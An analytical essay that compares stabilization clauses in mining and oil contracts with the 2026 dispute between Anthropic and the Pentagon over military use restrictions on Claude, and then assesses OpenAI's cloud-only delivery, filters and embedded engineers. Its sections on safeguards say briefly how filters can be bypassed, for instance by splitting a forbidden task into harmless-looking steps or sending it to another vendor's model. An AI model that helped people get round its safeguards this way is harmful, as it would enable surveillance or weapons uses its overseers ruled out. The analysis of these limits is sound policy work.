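Raymond Vernon, a Harvard economist, explained in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) why mining and oil companies often lose these negotiations. The company starts in the stronger position because the government has an unproven deposit and little expertise, while the company can invest in another country. The company also wants a large reward for the risk of finding nothing. If exploring a site costs 50 and only one site in four has ore worth mining, the company needs to make 200 from each success to break even.

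Once the company has found the ore and built the mine, the risk has passed. A return of 200 on an outlay of 50 now looks outrageous, especially to voters who never heard about the three failures. The company can't move the mine, so it will accept worse terms as long as staying is more profitable than leaving. Over the years, the government trains its own engineers and learns to read the company's accounts. Other companies may be willing to run a mine that somebody else paid for. This is Vernon's obsolescing bargain, the problem that stabilization clauses are meant to solve.

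The pattern has exceptions, because a company keeps some leverage if the government still needs something from it, such as money for an expansion or technology that keeps improving. Stephen Kobrin tested this in 1987 with data on more than 500 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in developing countries. He found that manufacturers didn't suffer the built-in loss of bargaining power typical of mining and oil.

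### How often contracts are reopened, and by whom

The best-known figures on renegotiation come from *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (2004), by the World Bank economist J. Luis Guasch. He collected data on more than 1,000 concessions, which are contracts that let a private company run something like a water system or toll road for a fixed period. Latin American and Caribbean governments granted these concessions between 1985 and 2000. The parties renegotiated 30% of them, on average only 2.2 years after the award. The share renegotiated was about 10% in electricity, 55% in transport and 74% in water.

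The operating company started 61% of the renegotiations, the government 26%, and both together 13%. The results also tended to favor the companies, since 62% of the renegotiations raised prices for users and only 19% lowered them. Guasch suspected that many companies had bid too low on purpose, expecting to improve the terms later. Once a company runs a city's water supply, the city can't easily replace it, and the rival bidders are no longer competing for the contract. Bargaining power can therefore shift toward either side, depending on which has become harder to replace.

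Guasch also found that the parties renegotiated 17% of concessions where a statute set the regulatory framework, 28% where a decree did, and 40% where only the contract did. This seems to favor putting important terms in legislation, but countries that pass detailed statutes may also have stronger courts and more experienced regulators, which this simple comparison does not account for.

Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin studied nationalization, the most extreme kind of government pressure, in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011). They compared the same countries at different oil prices from 1960 to 2006 and found that governments were more likely to nationalize when prices were high and when political institutions put few constraints on the executive. In their model, a government that seizes an oil company gains its profits but loses its efficiency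 and the trust of future investors. A high price raises the immediate gain, and a leader who faces few constraints can seize the company more easily.

Neither study tests whether a stabilization clause deters a government from reopening a contract, and there doesn't seem to be a convincing study that does. The effect is hard to measure because most contracts are secret and investors are more likely to demand a clause where they expect trouble. Suppose governments reopen 40 of 100 protected contracts in risky countries and 10 of 100 unprotected contracts in safe ones. The clause would appear to quadruple the risk, even if governments would have reopened 60 of the protected contracts without it.

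### Venezuela and Tanzania

In the 1990s, when oil was cheap, Venezuela offered foreign companies low royalties and taxes to develop the very heavy crude of the Orinoco Belt. Venezuela's congress approved the projects on condition that they didn't restrict the country's sovereign powers, so the companies got a more limited protection. Subsidiaries of the state oil company, PDVSA, promised to compensate them if the government took certain discriminatory measures.

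By 2007 the plants were running and oil sold for around $60 a barrel. President Hugo Chávez's government had already raised royalties and taxes. That February, it decreed that the four Orinoco projects must become joint companies in which PDVSA held at least 60%, and gave the foreign partners four months to agree. Chevron, BP, Total and Statoil accepted, though only Total and Statoil had to reduce their stakes. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips refused, and Venezuela took over their interests.

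ConocoPhillips won about $2 billion in 2018 under its contracts with PDVSA and about $8.7 billion in 2019 in a treaty case against Venezuela. PDVSA settled the first award, paid part of the settlement, and then defaulted. The companies that accepted the new terms kept producing oil but gave up much of what they had secured in their contracts. Venezuela acted when oil prices were high, as Ecuador did with its 2006 levy and as Guriev and his coauthors would predict.

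Tanzania used legislation to reopen its mining contracts. In March 2017 it banned exports of unprocessed gold and copper concentrate, which hit Acacia Mining especially hard. Acacia's agreements with the government included tax stabilization and international arbitration. In July, parliament passed laws that let it order the renegotiation of "unconscionable" terms in natural resource contracts. These included terms that restricted the state's sovereignty over its resources or created a special legal regime for one investor. If the parties failed to agree in time, the disputed terms would no longer have effect.

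The same month, Tanzania sent Acacia a bill for about $190 billion in taxes, interest and penalties, many times what the company was worth. Acacia started arbitration, but its majority owner, Barrick Gold, negotiated with the government directly and bought out the other shareholders in 2019. Barrick agreed to pay $300 million, give Tanzania 16% of the mines and split the mines' future economic benefits equally with the government. Tanzania lifted the export ban and accepted international arbitration for the new agreement. The old clauses may have improved Barrick's settlement, but they didn't preserve the original terms.

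### The Pentagon's demand to Anthropic

The most detailed public account of Anthropic's dispute is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those restrictions in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

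That fall, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Starting in December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Under Secretary Emil Michael. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

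On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Amodei. According to an Anthropic executive whose account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions.

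Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026), the Pentagon had offered some of Anthropic's own language on surveillance and autonomy. But Anthropic believed the department could still set the limits aside whenever it thought it necessary. thezvi, relying partly on private sources, reported that the Pentagon made further concessions at the end but insisted on being able to analyze large amounts of commercial and public data about Americans.

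At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase them out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic."

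OpenAI announced its own agreement that night. Reason's *Anthropic Labeled a Supply Chain Risk, Banned from Federal Government Contracts* reported that a State Department official then said the contract was based on the "all lawful use" standard that Elon Musk's xAI had also accepted.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. That same morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached a deal.

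More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the designation. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its defense-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." The total loss would be at least ten times the ceiling of its July 2025 agreement. Anthropic prepared the estimate for a lawsuit, so it had a reason to estimate high, but some customers did react. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

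### The Defense Production Act threat

Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that the Pentagon had treated Claude as vital enough to force Anthropic to supply it, then suddenly declared the company a risk. Judge Lin made the same point and counted it as evidence that the government didn't really believe Anthropic would sabotage its model. As bargaining tactics, though, the threats worked together, since one would take away Anthropic's customers and the other its ability to refuse the Pentagon.

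The government never issued an order under the act, so no court decided whether such an order could remove a use restriction. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment," as long as the supplier doesn't discriminate among customers. It can also reject an order for something it doesn't sell. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was an established term of sale and that it had never offered the Pentagon an unrestricted Claude.

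The Pentagon would probably have answered that "terms of sale" means things like price and delivery. It could also have pointed out that it already had the product. Lin found that the usage policy for the Pentagon was a purely contractual limit, so the government wouldn't have needed Anthropic to build anything new. The order would therefore have been easier to defend than one requiring the company to retrain its model.

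### The reasons each side gave

Michael set out the Pentagon's case in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change the model's behavior during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. He also wrote that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain." He later said that in a December meeting, Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon could call the company in real time to request an exception to a restriction.

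Michael was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court linked this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company didn't object to that use. Lin noted that Michael hadn't identified any attempt to stop it.

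The Pentagon's broader argument is about who should decide how the military fights. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that if it supplies something the military depends on and reserves control over lawful uses, commanders can't be sure what they will be able to do. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it doesn't explain why a contractor had to drop Anthropic even for work unrelated to the military.

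Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons was mainly technical. Amodei told Michael that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things existing law was not written to address. An "all lawful uses" term wouldn't address either concern, since a use can be legal but unreliable, or legal only because Congress hasn't considered it. Amodei also said publicly that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

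### The rulings in California and Washington

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. Challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic brought its other claims, including those against the posts by Trump and Hegseth, before Lin in California.

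Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two courts later reached opposite results.

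| | California court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The 2018 supply chain act |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Largely to punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
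| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

In the California case, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already running on military systems. It argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic planned to do this, and held that the government had retaliated against protected speech. She also noted that the Pentagon had prepared its written justification one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome.

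Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit's majority read the 2018 act much more broadly. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon can't use the same version forever. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the act covered deception and subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree "to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat."

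Lin's ruling gives only limited protection to a vendor that wants to keep a use restriction. It restored Anthropic's right to compete for government work, but Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor it liked. Her free speech ruling also depended on Anthropic's public criticism, so a company that quietly refused the same clause would have to rely on other grounds, such as her finding that the Pentagon had misused the statute. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a company's refusal can itself help justify excluding it if the Pentagon can link that refusal to a risk that the product won't work when needed.

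On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's ruling was still in effect when the D.C. Circuit decided (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026), so Anthropic remains excluded under one law but not the other.

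Even a complete court victory against the administration might not last. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, thought NSPM-11 could give the administration a "do-over" if it lost in court (Freedberg, 2026, *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*).

### OpenAI's amendment

OpenAI's contract, by contrast, soon became more restrictive. The company had negotiated it in about three days, according to thezvi, and critics quickly complained that it gave the military too much power without oversight. On Monday 2 March, chief executive Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance. "We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday," he said, as quoted in AFP's *OpenAI says to 'amend' Pentagon deal to ensure surveillance safeguards* (2026).

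If thezvi's account is right, the Pentagon had refused Anthropic a limit on purchased data similar to the one in the amendment only days before. It may have been more flexible with OpenAI because it needed a replacement for Claude. The United States had begun airstrikes on Iran on 28 February, and thezvi reported that Claude was still the only large language model running on classified networks. The Pentagon may also have thought that the amendment's opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws," meant the new promise would restrict it very little.

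This was closer to the pattern Guasch found, in which the company asks for better terms soon after winning the contract, though OpenAI wasn't asking for money. The pressure came from outside the contract, including from people the company needed. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

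Public pressure also had limits. The published changes dealt with surveillance and left the weapons clause as it was. Critics could comment only on the wording OpenAI chose to publish, and organizing a protest against a secret clause would be much harder.

### Where the comparison with mining holds

| | A mine or oilfield | An AI model sold to the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| What the company can't take elsewhere | Most of its investment | Security clearances, custom versions and integration work |
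| Rival suppliers | Often several companies willing to run a finished project | A few leading developers, some of which accept "any lawful use" |
| The government's cost of switching | Often low once the project is running, unless it needs the company's skills | Months of testing and rebuilding software |
| Power over the company's other business | Mostly limited to the host country | Extends to other agencies and military contractors |

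Anthropic's dispute resembles the obsolescing bargain in its timing. The Pentagon accepted the restrictions when it had no other large language model on its classified networks, and demanded their removal when rivals were ready to sign. As with oil, the government pushed hardest when the product had become most valuable to it. In both settings, a deal with one company weakens the bargaining position of the others. Once Chevron and Total had accepted Venezuela's terms, ExxonMobil's refusal could no longer stop Venezuela's plan. OpenAI's and xAI's deals weakened Anthropic's position in the same way, whatever the companies intended.

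The comparison does not hold for sunk assets, because Anthropic could still sell Claude to other customers. This helps explain how it could refuse and even offer to help with the handover.

The Pentagon was also partly locked in, because military staff had built Claude into important systems and replacing it took longer than Hegseth's announcement suggested. In late October, almost eight months after the designation, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reported that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. The water companies in Guasch's study gained leverage in the same way, by becoming difficult to replace. But this leverage shrinks as more vendors' models run on classified networks. When Google left Project Maven in 2018 after employee protests, Palantir quickly took over its contract.

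AI also changes much faster than a mine does, so a government that cuts off an AI company loses access to its next model, whereas one that takes over an oilfield has most of what it wanted. Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April, five weeks after the designation. Ten days later, Amodei was discussing possible collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports that Lin cited, the NSA began using Mythos around the same time. This fits Kobrin's finding that companies whose technology keeps changing can keep their bargaining power.

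The largest difference is the customer's power over the rest of the vendor's business. Venezuela could take ExxonMobil's Orinoco project but couldn't tell refineries in Texas to stop dealing with the company. Hegseth tried something close to that, and Lin held that he had no authority to order such a boycott. But the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, including when a contractor supplies it. A vendor that earns most of its money from companies with military contracts could lose much more than its own Pentagon deal.

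A well-drafted restriction doesn't protect a vendor from political pressure to renegotiate. Anthropic's restrictions survived, but the Pentagon turned to companies that had accepted "all lawful use." A vendor that expects a similar demand would do better to negotiate when the government needs something from it, such as a new model or the renewal of a service that rivals can't yet replace. It would also have more leverage if other vendors insisted on the same restriction, although coordinating contract terms with competitors could raise antitrust problems.

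## Technical control by the vendor as a substitute for a legal promise

A court can usually award a vendor only money, long after the breach. A filter can block a forbidden request before anyone can act on the answer. It also keeps working if the Pentagon rewrites Directive 3000.09, as long as the vendor still controls the filter. In its February post, OpenAI said that other AI companies had relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. It claimed that its setup would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines.

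Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy in Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers. The Northern District of California order describes a monitor that scored prompts for risk but couldn't block anything. Anthropic couldn't see the scores or the Pentagon's prompts. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know, according to The Intercept.

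### What each measure could stop or reveal

OpenAI's first measure is cloud-only delivery, in which the model stays on servers and the customer sends requests to it over a network. The Pentagon therefore has no copy to install in a drone or missile, and a weapon that loses its connection can no longer use the model. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Sam Altman said the agreement itself allows deployment only in "cloud networks." The Pentagon would need OpenAI's consent, and probably its engineers' help, to deploy the model outside the cloud.

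A vendor's control depends on who operates the servers and the software around the model. Cloud delivery doesn't necessarily give the vendor that control, and it doesn't limit what the customer asks the model to do. The Pentagon used Claude Gov through partner companies' platforms, and Anthropic could neither alter the model nor shut it down once it was deployed. OpenAI says it runs the safety software, but it hasn't said who runs the servers on the classified network.

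The second measure is a set of filters. These include classifiers, typically smaller models that check requests and answers for signs of a forbidden use. Filters work best when the request itself reveals the purpose. For example, a filter could probably catch an instruction to list everyone who attended a protest in Ohio and find their home addresses.

Filters do much worse when the answer depends on facts outside the text. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's agreement prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners, according to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026), so a filter might have to work out from a table of phone locations whether the phones belonged to Americans. An analyst could also split a forbidden project into harmless-looking steps. Experts have long warned that AI can combine scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of someone's life (Fortune,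 2026). A filter that checked each request separately could easily miss this.

Human approval is harder still to check. A source familiar with the negotiations told The Verge that classifiers couldn't confirm whether a person had reviewed a decision to attack, as quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. The software could require an approval code before releasing a target's coordinates, but the code would show only that somebody had entered it. A filter also can't detect whether people trust the software too much. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a discussion with Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the directive, concludes that the real risks have less to do with killer drones than with generals who trust their dashboards too much.

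Filters also make mistakes, and when forbidden requests are rare, a filter can block more legitimate requests than forbidden ones. Warren's July letter cites a Pentagon statement that its staff had generated tens of millions of prompts in five months, so a busy system might handle 200,000 a day. Suppose 20 of those are forbidden, and a filter catches 95% of them while wrongly blocking 0.1% of the rest. It would stop 19 forbidden requests a day and about 200 legitimate ones. A commander would have good reason to object if one of those 200 came from a unit under fire.

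It is also unclear whether OpenAI may block a use that the Pentagon considers lawful. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety software, but The Verge's anonymous source said the classifiers wouldn't be allowed to stop actions the government had determined were legal. That is weaker evidence than a company's public statement. Still, the contract permits "all lawful purposes," and the Pentagon could argue that a filter blocking a lawful use withholds something it paid for. Altman reportedly told staff that the company doesn't "get to make operational decisions." If the source is right, the filters enforce the government's interpretation of the law and would block less if the government adopted a looser policy.

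OpenAI's third measure is its own security-cleared staff, whom the company describes as "in the loop." The February amendment that The Intercept obtained says OpenAI engineers will help government employees set up and use the system, and allows their deployment to "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands. Being "in the loop" doesn't mean the engineers approve attacks, but one who works with a unit every day might notice if someone removed an approval screen or connected the model to a weapon.

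However, those engineers are there to make the system work, not to inspect it. A clearance doesn't give them access to every secret program, and the Pentagon decides which programs they see. If they discovered a breach, they couldn't describe it to colleagues who lack clearances, let alone to reporters. Asking questions can also damage the vendor's relationship with the Pentagon. In his memo, Emil Michael counted an Anthropic executive's question about one operation as evidence against the company.

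None of these measures affects other companies' models. Fudan University published an analysis arguing that when the military uses several suppliers at once, each becomes less able to enforce its own policies. If OpenAI's filter refused a task, an officer could send the task to another vendor's model.

### Whether a model in the cloud can direct an autonomous weapon

OpenAI's post says its deployment "would not permit powering fully autonomous weapons, as this would require edge deployment." Edge deployment means running the model on the weapon itself or on a device near it. The reasoning seems to be that an autonomous weapon has to keep working when an enemy jams its signal, so its AI has to be on board.

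CSIS calls the link to a human operator the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems, because most become useless when electronic warfare or distance cuts it. Cloud-only delivery keeps OpenAI's models out of a drone that has to find its own targets without a connection.

But Directive 3000.09's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on the operator's role, not on where the software runs. Transformer describes the Bumblebee, an AI-powered drone used in Ukraine, which can complete an attack alone after a person selects the target. If a model in a data center instead selected the target and sent it to the drone without anyone's approval, the drone's own software could finish the attack even if the enemy then jammed the connection. The model and drone would together have selected and engaged a target without an operator, although the model never left the cloud.

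Much of the technology for this already exists. According to Transformer, drones of the kind used in Ukraine often run a small vision program on a cheap onboard computer and leave everything else to the cloud. The Intercept cites a March report in the Wall Street Journal that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification." A model that can identify targets is only a few steps from one that attacks them without approval.

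Anthropic considered cloud-only delivery as a safeguard but rejected it, according to reporting in The Atlantic quoted by Transformer. Ross Andersen wrote in The Atlantic that the distinction between cloud and edge is "less a wall and more of a gradient," because drone networks can include cloud data centers and the military will want to keep them connected to the most capable models. CSIS makes a similar argument from the military's side, expecting the software that coordinates hundreds or thousands of drones to take over decisions from detecting a target to striking it.

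OpenAI's argument therefore rules out one way of building an autonomous weapon, and perhaps not the way a large language model would most likely be used. To rule out the other, OpenAI would have to prevent its model's output from reaching a weapon without a person's approval, which it might do by controlling the connections between its model and other military software. The published excerpts don't mention any such control.

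### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

AI companies use separate filters and also train their models to refuse some requests. A consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to prioritize targets for drone strikes. In September 2026, the outlet reported on a Pentagon contract document that sought "OpenAI Mission Models," defined there as models "designed for national security use cases" with "minimal refusal rates."

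The document, labeled P00003, was a version of OpenAI's contract. A separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003. OpenAI said that the released text was an earlier draft, that the company had rejected the language about refusals, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it.

The government's account changed several times. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that this one was the signed version, but hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, told the outlet to disregard that confirmation. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, then suggested it might be a draft and promised a full explanation, but stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said it wasn't the final version and that the correct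 one would follow, but gave no definite date. A Pentagon spokesperson finally said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI."

As of early December 2026, no corrected document appears to be public. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since the February signatures could apply to a later text with the same label, and both parties now deny that the phrase is in force. The signed version of P00003 would settle the matter, but neither party has released it. The government also redacted the matching section of the 27 February contract.

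Even if OpenAI had agreed to "minimal refusal", the phrase wouldn't prove that it had abandoned its restrictions. Military and intelligence staff have legitimate reasons to ask about explosives or disease outbreaks. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A separate filter could also block surveillance of Americans even if the model itself rarely refused. But Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant little or no safeguards. The document does show that somebody at the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals. That person would probably resist a vendor that tried to add some later.

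### What NSPM-11 leaves room for

OpenAI announced its safeguards more than three months before President Trump signed NSPM-11. The White House memorandum bars companies from being able to block, disable or degrade a system the military depends on, or to materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval." Agencies must enforce this rule "through contractual clauses or other means."

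The grammar leaves it unclear whether government approval would excuse all of these acts or only modification. The White House fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, takes the broader view that nobody may disable, degrade or modify such a system "without prior approval." Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official writing for CFR, reads the memorandum the same way and sums it up as no "kill switches." Under the broader reading, a vendor can keep a safeguard that the government has approved.

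| Technical measure | Does it fit NSPM-11? | What it could do for a use restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into a version that the Pentagon has tested and accepted | Probably, since the vendor changes nothing after delivery | Block some forbidden requests until the Pentagon switches models |
| A filter whose updates need the Pentagon's approval | Probably | Block known kinds of misuse, although the Pentagon could reject a stricter update |
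| A filter that the vendor can update alone | Probably not, if an update could block important uses | Respond quickly to new kinds of misuse |
| Usage records that the vendor can read but not act on automatically | Yes, if the Pentagon agrees to share them | Reveal some breaches without stopping them |
| A remote shutdown switch | No, unless the government controls when the vendor may use it | Stop every use of the model, including permitted ones |

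OpenAI says it runs and updates the filters at its "full discretion", which sounds most like the third row. But the Pentagon may have a right, which OpenAI hasn't mentioned, to approve updates, or the parties may have changed the arrangement since June.

The word "capability" also causes a problem for cloud delivery, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can always switch them off, whatever it has promised. The reference to "contractual clauses" suggests that a promise not to do so might be enough. If officials wanted to remove the capability itself, the model would have to run on servers that the government or another contractor controls, and OpenAI would lose much of the control it advertised.

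The memorandum also requires systems to be "controllable," which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That requirement could justify logs, alarms and even an off switch, as long as the government can use them. A vendor could build those tools for the Pentagon, but they would help enforce the vendor's restriction only if officials wanted to enforce it.

### Who has to trust whom

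The Pentagon's security argument applies even to a well-meaning vendor. If a company can change a model while troops are using it, a mistaken update could disable the model, and a hacker who broke into the company might be able to do so deliberately. In his memo, Michael warned of a "black box controlled by a hostile party." CSIS thinks the military should own its drone-coordination software for a similar reason, to protect it from "CEO-level decisions" and damage to a supplier's reputation.

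These concerns didn't apply well to Claude. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that a deployed model doesn't change on its own and that the company has to train a new model to replace it. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. Tests might still miss a secret change that affected a future model only in rare situations, and the D.C. Circuit later accepted that a vendor's influence over new versions could be a supply chain risk. But the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

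If the danger is a vendor's power to alter a working system, OpenAI's published design poses that danger more directly than Anthropic's did. The Pentagon still signed with OpenAI on the day it announced Anthropic's designation. It may have trusted OpenAI more, or OpenAI's filters may give the company less power than its post implies. Amodei took the second view in an internal memo that leaked to The Information, calling the safety layer "safety theater," though he was writing about a rival within hours of losing the Pentagon's business.

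The vendor can argue that a restriction nobody can check is only as reliable as the customer's word. Monitoring would also make legal remedies more useful. In the earlier example of a $20 million agreed payment, if shared records raised the chance of proving a secret breach from 5% to 50%, the expected cost of such a breach would rise from $1 million to $10 million. The vendor still couldn't interrupt an operation. The Pentagon could reasonably object that the records would expose its plans, so it would probably insist that only staff with security clearances read them.

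OpenAI asks the public for the same kind of trust. The Intercept (2026) reported that when an X user pressed Katrina Mulligan for the contract's wording in March, she replied that she wasn't "obligated to share contract language." The redacted "System Oversight" section of the February amendment might show whether OpenAI's filters can block a request or only record it.

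## Whether vendors should be able to fix the rules, and the alternatives

Even if a vendor could write a restriction that no later government could escape, it might be wrong to do so. Voters can replace a president or a member of Congress, but they have no say in who runs OpenAI or Anthropic. A use restriction gives such a company some influence over how the military fights. If later changes in law can't alter the restriction, officials who sign a contract in 2026 could limit what an administration elected in 2028 may do.

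The Pentagon objects mainly to a company setting the rules. Under Secretary Emil Michael concluded from the Anthropic dispute that you can't put the military's rules "in the hands of one private company," as Toh and Mullins quote him. The argument is strong for uses that Congress has debated and allowed, because a vendor that forbids them is second-guessing elected lawmakers. It is weaker for uses that Congress has never considered, because an "any lawful use" clause leaves those decisions to Pentagon officials, who may make them in secret.

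Tillipman objects to both sides' approach because a contract binds only the parties that signed it and, unlike a statute, doesn't come out of public debate. She cites OpenAI's March amendment on surveillance, which followed a user boycott and an open letter supporting Anthropic signed by hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. Altman posted an internal memo about the new terms on X, and no formal legal review had prompted them. The amendment probably improved the contract, but OpenAI and the Pentagon could reverse it just as informally. Tillipman thinks Congress and the courts should settle questions like these.

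### The right to decline a sale

A vendor that won't supply its model for unapproved attacks leaves Congress free to permit them and the Pentagon free to carry them out with other software. Similarly, a shipyard that builds only unarmed patrol boats leaves the navy free to buy armed ships elsewhere. The vendor has withheld a product, as sellers normally may, and the Pentagon accepted the terms when it signed.

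Most federal contracts let the government terminate for convenience, so a new defense secretary who dislikes a restriction can stop buying the model at a modest cost. This also makes the worry about binding future administrations much weaker, as does the fact that governments make much longer commitments when they sell 30-year bonds.

Both arguments depend on the government having other suppliers. If only three companies made models good enough for a task and all three refused to allow it, their refusal would work much like a ban that nobody voted for. Toh and Mullins argue that the military has been drifting toward this kind of dependence for decades. Taxpayers paid to develop the Maven Smart System, a platform the military has used for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the government. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to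 develop and oversee parts of its AI, especially the data systems. That would make the military less dependent on any one vendor without forcing companies to permit uses they object to.

### The Baku-Tbilisi-Ceyhan pipeline

Human rights groups raised a related objection to stabilization clauses two decades earlier. In 1999, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Turkey signed a treaty to support an oil pipeline of almost 1,800 kilometers from Baku, on the Caspian Sea, through Georgia to the Turkish port of Ceyhan. A consortium led by BP then signed a separate agreement with each government.

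The agreements could last up to 60 years and generally took priority over each country's other laws, except its constitution. Their economic equilibrium clauses covered environmental, health and safety laws as well as taxes.

In *Human Rights on the Line*, a May 2003 report focused on Turkey, Amnesty International argued that Turkey would hesitate to protect workers and people along the route if the consortium could bill it for each new rule. Turkey was then reforming its human rights laws because it wanted to join the European Union. The agreement also let the authorities interrupt the project only in response to a serious and imminent threat, such as a danger to public safety. Amnesty estimated that about 30,000 people who weren't parties to the agreement would have to give up rights over their land.

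Amnesty was making a prediction, since construction had barely begun. But the deterrent it described would leave little evidence, because a ministry that expects a $50 million claim may drop the rule before any case reaches an arbitrator.

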